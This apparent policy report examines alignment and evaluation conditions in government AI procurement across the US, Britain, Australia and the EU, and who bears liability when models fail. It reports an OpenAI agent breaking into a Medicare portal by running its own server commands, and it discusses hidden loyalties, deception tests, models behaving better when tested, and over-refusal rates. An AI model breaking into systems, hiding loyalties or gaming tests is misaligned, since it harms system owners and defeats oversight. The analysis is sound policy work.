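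The June draft was stricter about model behaviour than the first draft in March, which had required contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to follow the truthfulness and neutrality principles. Under the June draft, contractors had to *ensure* that the model followed them, and could not introduce partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. No developer can guarantee that a language model's output will always be true, so a literal reading would have put every contractor in breach from the first day.

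The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell through GSA, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from normal commercial practice and did not make clear when it applied. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer whose model anyone can download may not know that a contractor has put it in a government system, so it can hardly promise to report incidents there. PSC also asked GSA to phase the rules in and reduce the burden on contractors.

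GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. The main changes were:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with some exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow both | Contractor must ensure both | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
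| Other suppliers | Prime contractor responsible for their compliance | Separate duties for four types of supplier | Duties passed to subcontractors that handle government data; prime contractor must vet and oversee them |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US-run models | Preference for US-run models, with some exceptions for open models |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, including incidents at third parties | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
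| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% |

### What the final clause requires

The final rule weakened the requirements on model behaviour most. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* explains that the rule replaced the two principles with a single duty for the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This is still an alignment condition, but a weak one, because the contractor can meet it even if the model often gives false answers. To prove a breach, the government would have to show that the contractor had not tried hard enough, and the developer would hold much of the evidence.

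GSA's clause no longer mentions neutrality, but M-26-04 still requires agencies to address it in their contracts. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality term to the order. A small agency could easily assume that GSA's clause is enough.

More of the testing terms survived. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government kept its right to test models and can suspend their use at any time. The contractor's share of decommissioning costs is now limited to 25%, presumably of the contract's value. If so, the contractor would owe almost nothing under a OneGov deal that costs an agency 42 cents. Suspension is a much stronger remedy in such cases because it does not depend on how much the agency paid.

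The final clause includes an evaluation condition, because it gives GSA the right to test a model and requires the contractor to allow the tests. But the clause does not oblige anyone to run them, so GSA might never discover that a model was unsafe. The clause also sets no pass mark, so GSA could find a serious problem and still keep the model, as it kept Grok on its price list.

The government now gets more warning of changes to the model. According to Legal 500, the contractor must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as a new model. If the developer decides to withdraw a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning of the decision and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. Separate rules cover emergency changes and losses of safety or performance. Thirty days would be enough to repeat existing tests on a new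 version, but probably not to design new ones.

MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes another term that matters for agents. The system must give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. When it reasons, searches or takes actions to reach an answer, it must summarise the steps it recorded. If an agent deletes an archive, officials should therefore be able to see that it did so, and perhaps in which step. They may still not learn why, because they are not entitled to an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The term would help officials restore the archive afterwards, but it would prevent the deletion only if someone was watching.

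Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. They may not have to report a false or biased answer, because such an answer does not in itself violate a promise to make reasonable efforts.

The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's commercial agreements, so a usage policy can limit what an agency does with a model only where the policy does not contradict the clause. The March version was worse for developers because it would have licensed use for any lawful purpose.

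Since 19 October the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations, and officials can add it to older contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update of its Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November and to extend it to existing schedule contracts through mass modifications. For now it is a "deviation", a change GSA can make to its own purchasing rules without full rulemaking. A formal rule, with another round of public comments, is due to follow. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

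### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a programme with several frontier developers that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so a model that misbehaved on its systems could do unusually serious harm.

A letter to contracting officers from the Department of Energy (2026) makes M-26-04's truthfulness and neutrality requirements mandatory for purchases across the department, including at the National Nuclear Security Administration. But the letter concerns procurement in general, and it is unclear whether the Genesis Mission agreements contain comparable terms. The government and developers sometimes cooperate under memoranda of understanding, which describe what the two sides hope to do together and may not involve a purchase. Purchasing rules would not normally apply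 to such an agreement, even if a developer's model ended up working on the department's data.

The distinction matters more for a research programme than for office software, because an agent that plans experiments or runs code on a supercomputer needs broad permissions, and its users may not notice for some time if it exceeds them. The department could put conditions on access to its computers and data instead of on payment, for example by admitting only agents that have passed a test of whether they stay within their permissions.

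### Conditions that US buyers do not impose

No known US purchasing rule requires a model to pass a test for deception, hidden loyalties or unauthorized actions. The existing terms address these dangers only indirectly. M-26-04 lets an agency ask for the vendor's honesty scores, and GSA could add tests for any of the three to its own benchmarks without changing the clause.

A test for deception would give a model a reason to mislead its user and check whether it did. For example, a tester could ask an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts that cannot be reconciled, and see whether it reported that it could not or invented a figure to make them match. An ordinary truthfulness benchmark would probably not detect such deception, because its questions are about the world, not the agent's own work.

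A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve a person, company or foreign state. It might answer thousands of questions fairly but recommend one supplier whenever a contract is above a certain value. M-26-04's neutrality principle covers partisan and ideological judgments, so it might not apply to a commercial loyalty, though GSA's March draft did ask contractors to disclose known commercial biases. Tests are weakest at detecting hidden loyalties because the tester has to guess what would trigger the behaviour. An agency might learn more from evidence about who had access to the training process and how the developer checked the data than from tests.

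Authorization is easier to test. A tester can put an agent in a copy of the agency's records system, give it more access than its task needs, and count how often it exceeds its authority. But even if the agent never did so in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handled 100,000 tasks a month would exceed its authority about 1,000 times. An agency should therefore also limit what the agent can delete, however well it does in the test.

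The best argument against such conditions is that tests of model behaviour are not yet reliable. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and a poor test could exclude a good product or give officials false confidence in a bad one. But the government made ideological neutrality a contract requirement without waiting for a reliable way to measure it, and an agent's respect for its permissions is easier to define and observe. The choice of conditions seems to reflect the administration's political priorities more than what testers can measure.

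### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a different kind of condition in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will commit crimes for them. In their view, the law can give an AI agent duties without giving it rights or treating it as a person.

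The argument is strongest for governments. An official who wants to spy illegally on a political opponent currently needs other people to collect the records, write the software and keep quiet. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a court. If AI agents do the same work and obey every order, the official no longer needs those people, and one of the main practical checks on abuse of power disappears. A purchase condition could keep part of that check without requiring Congress to regulate every private use of AI.

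An all-lawful-uses clause should in theory be compatible with such agents, since they would refuse only what the law forbids. GSA's March draft would also have allowed these refusals, because a refusal based on law does not come from a supplier's "discretionary policies".

The difficulty is who decides what the law forbids. Officials often disagree in good faith, and courts may take years to settle the matter. A February 2025 executive order requires executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. An agent that relied on its own reading would therefore be more independent than the government's lawyers, but one that relied on the attorney general's could help with the kind of abuse that worries O'Keefe and his co-authors. In practice, the developer's training would shape the agent's reading, which would revive the Pentagon's complaint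 that a private company was deciding what the military could do. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes refusals riskier unless the government itself has asked for them.

An agent also has only the information its users give it. An official could falsely claim that a judge had approved a search, or divide an illegal project into tasks that each look innocent. And an agent that follows the law would not prevent harm that the law allows, such as the mass surveillance that concerned Anthropic.

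A narrower version avoids some of these problems. Military law requires soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders, but not to resolve hard legal questions. An agent could likewise refuse only clear crimes, such as fabricating evidence for a court, and send doubtful cases to an official outside the chain of command that gave the order.

A buyer would have to test how often a model refuses lawful requests as well as how often it obeys unlawful ones. Suppose an agency's AI agents receive a million requests a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If the agents refuse 95% of the unlawful requests and 0.5% of the lawful ones, they will stop 95 illegal acts and about 5,000 legal ones. Employees who saw that roughly 98% of refusals were mistaken would soon look for a way around them. Referring doubtful cases to a person would make each mistake less harmful, but the agency would need enough reviewers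 to handle about 20 cases every working day.

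## Supplier conditions in Britain, Australia and the European Union

Australia, Britain and the European Union ask more of their AI suppliers than the United States does, at least on paper. Australia has an optional contract template under which a supplier can lose its contract if its AI system fails an agreed test. Britain's Ministry of Defence orders its staff to demand evidence from suppliers, but the order binds officials rather than companies. The European Union regulates developers directly, but its law excludes military and national security uses.

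### Britain's rules for defence AI

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, tells staff at Britain's Ministry of Defence how to develop, buy and use AI. In 2025 the ministry still described it as its main policy framework for AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

JSP 936 places the risk inside the ministry. Each of its main organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal. Staff rate the ethical risk of each use, and the rating decides who has to approve it:

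| Risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organization that wants to use the AI |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

The rating covers only the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards could therefore rate a dangerous use as moderate and never send it to the senior officials who should see it.

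The operator is not solely to blame for what a system does. The ministry must name the people responsible for each factor that contributes to an outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level reviews it.

AI that the ministry buys must meet the same standard of confidence as AI it builds itself. Staff must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product reliable enough for its purpose. For safety-related uses, suppliers must show that they have the right people, processes and experience, and provide evidence that the product is safe. A supplier that builds on other companies' software must give "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The rules also require documentation of where all training and test data came from.

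This goes further than Biden's 2024 framework, which mainly required suppliers to describe the training data. But a supplier has to comply only if the ministry's staff put the requirements in its contract. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* classes the document as applying mainly to government. JSP 936 also only recommends some useful terms. For example, contracts "should" consider access to data, algorithms and models, but "should" in JSP 936 means good practice rather than an obligation.

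### Buying a general model under JSP 936

If an integrator offered the British Army a tool that used an American frontier model to summarize intelligence reports, JSP 936 would apply because it covers decision-support tools. JSP 936 excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk, so the same model can fall inside or outside the rules depending on what it is used to write.

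The project team would first have to define the conditions the tool is meant to work in, including the types of report, languages and users. This is harder for a general model than for software that recognizes tanks, because the developer built the model for almost any task. The person who owns the risk would then need to know enough about the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses to understand the danger of using it. Because the model is foreign, the Responsible AI Senior Officer or a delegate must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

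Testing must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including realistic edge cases. It must also show that the system behaves safely when given unexpected input, such as a report in a language it does not support. If the developer updates the model, the team has to test old behaviours as well as new ones, in case improving one task has made another worse.

The rule on training data is the hardest to meet. A developer that trained its model on much of the public web can't document the origin of every page, and may not want to reveal what it knows. JSP 936 permits "tailoring", which lets staff depart from an impossible requirement if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry describes the whole document as "the aiming point or ideal end state". If a supplier's evidence is inadequate, the ministry's own team may have to do more assurance work, and it must reject the AI only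 if too much uncertainty remains.

This flexibility is reasonable because, as the ministry accepts, it may be impossible to explain an individual machine-learning decision in human terms. The ministry relies on testing to establish how well a system performs overall. Officials may learn more about the summarizing tool by testing it on a few hundred real intelligence reports than by reading a list of the websites it was trained on. But if an adversary has poisoned the training data, tests are a poor substitute for knowing where the data came from.

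JSP 936 makes the Ministry of Defence responsible for most prevention and testing, using evidence from the supplier. The ministry must also explain its use of AI, since its leaders have to keep evidence that can assure ministers and, through them, Parliament. JSP 936 has no rule on who pays for harm.

Outsiders may struggle to check how this works in practice. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide produced with the government's defence laboratory, the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public. Suppliers can learn more from a handbook by the ministry's Defence AI Centre. The law firm Burges Salmon calls the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and support it with evidence. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has accepted contract terms based on JSP 936.

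### The British memoranda and the AI Security Institute

The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The memoranda describe plans to cooperate on subjects such as public services, research and AI security, but they are not legally binding. A department that wants to buy Claude or ChatGPT still needs a contract, and the memoranda do not settle its terms. They contain no alignment or evaluation conditions, because no purchase depends on them, and they do not make anyone responsible for a failure in a government system.

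Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests frontier models, sometimes before release. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation for early access and cannot stop a release. No known British rule requires a department to read the institute's results before buying a model, or to reject one that tested badly.

A defence team could still use the institute's findings as part of the evidence that JSP 936 requires, especially on dangers that few departments could test for themselves. But the team would also have to test its own finished tool.

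### Australia's contract terms

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, published model AI clauses in March 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) from AGS, the government's law office, the clauses were meant for custom-built systems and for services in which the seller might use AI. A full contract template followed later that year. According to techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*, it covers off-the-shelf AI sold as a cloud service, which is how most agencies would buy a frontier model.

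The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* has one set of terms for an off-the-shelf product and another for a product that the supplier also configures and monitors, or builds specially. With an off-the-shelf product, the supplier is responsible for the underlying system and the agency for any refinements it makes. The main terms for that case are:

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Status in the template |
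|---|---|---|
| Routine testing | Test and monitor "in accordance with the AI Technical Standard and best industry practice" | Standard |
| Acceptance test | Get the agency's written approval, by a set date, that the system meets agreed criteria | Optional |
| Model changes | Give details "at least 90 days prior" to a change, and repeat any acceptance tests | Standard |
| Human oversight | Ensure that the system can be "effectively overseen and monitored by humans" | Standard |
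| Emergency stop | Provide a "circuit-breaker" that the agency can operate itself | Standard |
| Incidents | Notify the agency immediately of a known or suspected AI incident or hazard | Standard |
| Wrong or unexpected behaviour | Notify the agency immediately | Optional |

The acceptance test is an evaluation condition. An agency could require an AI agent to complete 500 trial tasks without exceeding its permissions, and end the contract if the agent failed. No known US purchasing rule sets such a pass mark. But the template lets the agency choose the criteria, so a careless buyer could pick a test that almost any model would pass. A second version of the term has no pass mark, but lets the agency end the contract after a trial and pay only what it already owes.

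Australian agencies would get 90 days' notice of model changes, three times as much as GSA gets, and the term covers retraining and tuning as well as new versions. But an agency can insist on retesting only if its original contract included acceptance tests, which are optional. The term also applies to corrections. Read literally, it would make an agency wait 90 days for a fix that stopped outsiders from hijacking its AI agent, although another clause requires the supplier to repair faults within a fixed number of business days. An agency should add an exception for urgent fixes.

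Australia's circuit-breaker requires the supplier of an off-the-shelf system to stop it immediately on learning of an AI incident or hazard. This is almost the reverse of Trump's June 2026 rule that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The difference makes sense if the Australian system sorts grant applications and the American one defends a ship. But an immediate stop can also do harm in civilian work, for example if a hospital depends on the system. Under the template's terms for configured and custom-built systems, a supplier that thinks stopping would do greater and irreversible harm must call the agency to find a solution. The off-the-shelf terms lack this exception.

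Australia's template also limits the effect of a developer's usage policy. Terms that an employee accepts by clicking "I agree" have no effect, and extra terms apply only if the agency has agreed to them in writing. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to negotiate its usage restrictions into the contract. The template has no all-lawful-uses clause, so the parties could agree to such restrictions.

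### Would a frontier developer sign?

A careful developer would probably object to some of these terms. One requires the supplier to ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person". This is an alignment condition that no developer can guarantee to meet, like the truthfulness duty in GSA's June 2026 draft. The version for configured and custom-built systems also requires the supplier to provide the information an agency needs to understand "the logic behind an individual AI Output", though Britain's defence ministry accepts that such an explanation may not exist.

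The supplier is often a reseller or integrator, and would take on more risk than the developer. It remains fully responsible for the service even after the agency has approved the underlying model. If the developer retired that model at short notice, the supplier could be unable to give the promised 90 days' warning unless the developer had agreed to matching terms.

Agencies can leave out any of these terms. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier model clauses as not mandatory, and the Digital Transformation Agency offers its template as guidance only. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has signed a contract that contains these terms. The Digital Transformation Agency also negotiated a five-year government-wide agreement with Microsoft that covers AI. Computer Weekly's *Australia inks five-year deal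 with Microsoft to drive AI and cloud adoption* describes the agreement's prices, discounts and skills fund, but not any safety terms.

Some narrower duties are firmer. Under the Australian government's AI plan for the public service, suppliers on government-wide arrangements will have to disclose any plans to use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174* shows that officials also added AI record-keeping terms to standard contracts for consultants and told agencies to use them. These measures help an agency know what its suppliers are doing, but they set no requirements for how a model behaves. The law firm Maddocks expects the government to publish further AI clauses under the plan.

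Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* is mandatory for government agencies. It requires them to appoint accountable officials (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). The policy's second version, in effect since December 2025, also requires agencies to name someone accountable for each significant use of AI and to assess its impact. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. The contract template requires suppliers to comply with the policy as well, which would turn an internal rule into a contractual duty, but it is unclear what a developer would have to do to comply with a rule about appointing officials.

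An agency that used the whole template would give its supplier much of the responsibility for prevention and testing, and a greater duty to explain than any American rule does. The version for off-the-shelf systems requires the supplier to keep automatic logs and give the agency access to them. The other version lets an agency ask for a report every three months with each test's result and the causes of any failure, and reserve the right to publish these reports. An agency can also arrange for the price to fall when the service misses agreed targets.

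### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Unlike the British and Australian documents, it binds companies whether or not a customer puts its requirements in a contract. It divides duties among the company that provides a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organization that uses the system, called the deployer. If a benefits office bought a tool for assessing claims, the duties would be:

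| Party | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI or Anthropic | Document the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data; for the most capable models, also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| System provider | The software company that built the tool | Manage risks, test accuracy and security, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's standards |
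| Deployer | The benefits office | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep logs and assess its effect on people's rights before using it |

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025. The duties in the other two rows apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. The EU has postponed these duties, so they were not yet in force in late 2026.

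A public body can take on more legal responsibility than it expects. If a benefits office buys a general chatbot and sets it up in-house to assess claims, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and may legally become the system's provider. The office would then have to do the testing and documentation that it would otherwise have left to a software company. The model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would still be responsible for the model, but not for the office's decision to use it on claims.

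The Act assigns responsibility for prevention and testing more clearly than any of the purchasing rules do, and it gives everyone in the supply chain some duty to explain. It mostly leaves compensation to other laws. It does not make government purchases conditional on testing the model. The developer evaluates its own model, but the European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market.

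Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but this did not exempt it from the law.

### The EU's model clauses and the military exclusion

European public buyers can also use model contractual clauses, which a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer has accepted either.

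The full version turns the Act's duties on system providers into promises to the buyer, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A benefits office could therefore enforce these duties through its contract before the law itself takes effect. The clauses cover the underlying model in much less detail. They also leave out payment and liability, so the buyer has to set out elsewhere in the contract what the supplier is paid or owes if the system fails.

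The EU AI Act imposes no duties on AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a system is sold to both an army and a police force, the Act still covers its use by the police.

If an army buys a model that is also sold to the public, it benefits indirectly from the Act, because the developer must test and document that model. A version made only for military users would probably be exempt from these duties. A European defence ministry that wanted its supplier to test such a version would have to require this in the contract.

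## Who pays and who explains when a model fails in government use

No public evidence yet shows that a frontier model caused serious harm inside a government system. The most serious suspected case is an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, and the Pentagon has not released its report. If someone proved such a case, US law would make it hard for the victims to recover money from the government and only somewhat easier to recover it from the developer.

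### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. More than four months later the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of a Pentagon investigation, as AP (2026) reported.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian naval facility, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but the note was in a separate system. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still marked the building as a military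 target when the coding reached Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

AI was involved through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for planning strikes, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The Minab site came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Human checks had also weakened. Hegseth had cut the teams that assess harm to civilians by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, though the rules did not require one to.

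Earlier reports had suggested that AI was not at fault. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who blamed the people who analysed satellite photos and compiled target lists. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that officials had told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. These accounts are largely compatible with Bloomberg's. People left false information in a database, the software passed it on, and other people trusted the software to catch the error.

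Claude's role is even less certain. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that this strike did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered part of Maven. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude processed the Minab file. Anthropic could not settle the question alone, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

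Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but said users can come to expect more of an AI system than the contract promises. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though US courts do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

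More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what part AI had played, but it declined to answer, citing its investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though the finding is not binding.

### Venezuela and the civilian record

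The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) could not confirm exactly what Claude did. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit using Claude to help with violence. But the company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, so the reports do not establish a breach, and they do not describe a mistake by Claude. Anthropic told Fox News, in a story carried by WRGA News, that it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude "for any specific operation, classified or otherwise".

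The clearest civilian case is still Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did no known harm. There seems to be no documented case of a commercial frontier model wrongly cutting off someone's benefits or causing a similar loss. Such errors may have happened unnoticed, since a claimant who receives a wrong decision has little chance of learning that a model contributed to it.

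### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent itself, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get certain information from the site, it found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

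Nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages show what happened next. The table follows the account in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, with dates in Australian time:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
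| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates its impact as low and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to report even partial information. Information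 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

OpenAI was the obvious party to explain the Medicare breach because it had trained the agent, given it the task and kept the record of what it did. Little about the breach was classified, so members of parliament could question Kwon in public. But the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote at one point that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The government released the documents in late November at a senator's request.

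Better purchasing terms would not have helped much in this case, because the reporting duty in Australia's contract template binds only suppliers, and OpenAI was not acting as Services Australia's supplier when its agent broke in. Only a general law could have set a deadline for OpenAI to tell the agency. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and is examining whether the breach was illegal.

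### When someone can sue the US government

A person harmed by a US government system faces sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over many injuries that government employees negligently cause. The act has several exceptions and limits that would matter for AI:

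| Exception or limit | Claims it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary function | Claims over policy judgments, even bad ones | An agency chooses a cheaper, less accurate model |
| Misrepresentation | Losses from relying on false information from the government | A chatbot gives a business the wrong filing deadline |
| Combatant activities | Claims arising from combat in wartime | An air strike hits the wrong building |
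| Foreign country | Claims arising abroad | A faulty system injures a visitor at an overseas base |
| Contractors | Claims over a contractor's own negligence | An integrator's engineer gives an agent too many permissions |

A claimant would have to find a person who was careless, such as the official who let an AI agent stop payments without checking its work, because software is not an employee. The government would probably reply that deciding how much to rely on AI is a policy judgment. This reply is weaker if the official broke a specific rule, because the Supreme Court has held that an employee has no discretion to ignore a mandatory instruction. If an agency had skipped the budget office's mandatory test for high-impact systems without a waiver, a claimant could argue that the exception for discretionary functions did not apply. The government would have a stronger defense if the agency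 had tested the system badly, because the rules leave much of the method to the agency's judgment.

The claimant would also have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for the same conduct. Many government decisions, such as ending a disability payment, have no close private equivalent.

### The contractor defence and *Hencely v. Fluor*

Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity. Their main defence in cases about equipment comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required an outward-opening hatch, so the manufacturer could not have satisfied both the contract and the safety duty that the father claimed under state law. The Court held that federal law overrides,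 or "preempts", a state-law claim over a design defect when three conditions hold:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

Several federal appeals courts later gave contractors wider protection in war zones. They reasoned that because Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat, it must also have wanted to shield contractors working under military command from state law. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning on 22 April 2026.

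The case concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that provided services at the base. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man, had let him borrow tools he did not need and had not escorted him off the base as its rules required. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

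In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal law did not block Hencely's suit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue. The military had told Fluor to employ Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave this employee unsupervised. The ruling let Hencely continue his case but did not award him damages.

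Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which had known of the bomber's Taliban past and approved him anyway. He argued that the trial could then expose sensitive documents and leave a jury to judge wartime decisions. The majority answered that Congress can pass a law if it wants contractors protected. Congress has already done so for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists a similar law for combat as one of several options.

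### Does the defence fit a general model?

The government contractor defence usually fits a general-purpose model badly. Justice Thomas repeated an example from Boyle in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. The maker can meet the contract and also include the safety features that state law requires, so it has no defence if it leaves them out. A frontier model is usually much closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter in Boyle, because an agency asks for something that can summarize files and the developer chooses the data, training and safeguards. The Court added that a "stock model" would generally get no protection, which seems to describe the versions of ChatGPT or Claude that civilian agencies buy.

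Claude Gov is a harder case, since Anthropic does not offer it to the public. But a product made for one type of customer is not necessarily built to that customer's precise specifications. Anthropic would have to show that the government had approved the feature that caused the damage.

A developer would have a better defence if the government had ordered a particular behaviour. If Google removed a safety filter at the Pentagon's request, as its contract could reportedly require, and warned of the danger, the defence would probably cover injuries caused by the missing filter. It would not cover harm from a made-up fact in a Gemini medical summary, because nobody asked for that. An all-lawful-uses clause does not change this, because it permits wide use of the model without showing that the government approved the model's faults.

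Alignment and evaluation conditions could therefore affect who pays as well as how a model behaves. A promise of "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, as in GSA's clause, is too vague to be a precise specification. A numerical pass mark is a harder case. Suppose a contract accepts a model that leaves an important fact out of no more than 2% of test summaries. The model meets the standard, but one of its omissions causes a patient's death. The developer could argue that the government knowingly accepted some omissions. The patient's family could reply that approving an error rate did not mean approving this error. No court appears to have decided the question, so the parties should not assume that passing a test gives the developer immunity.

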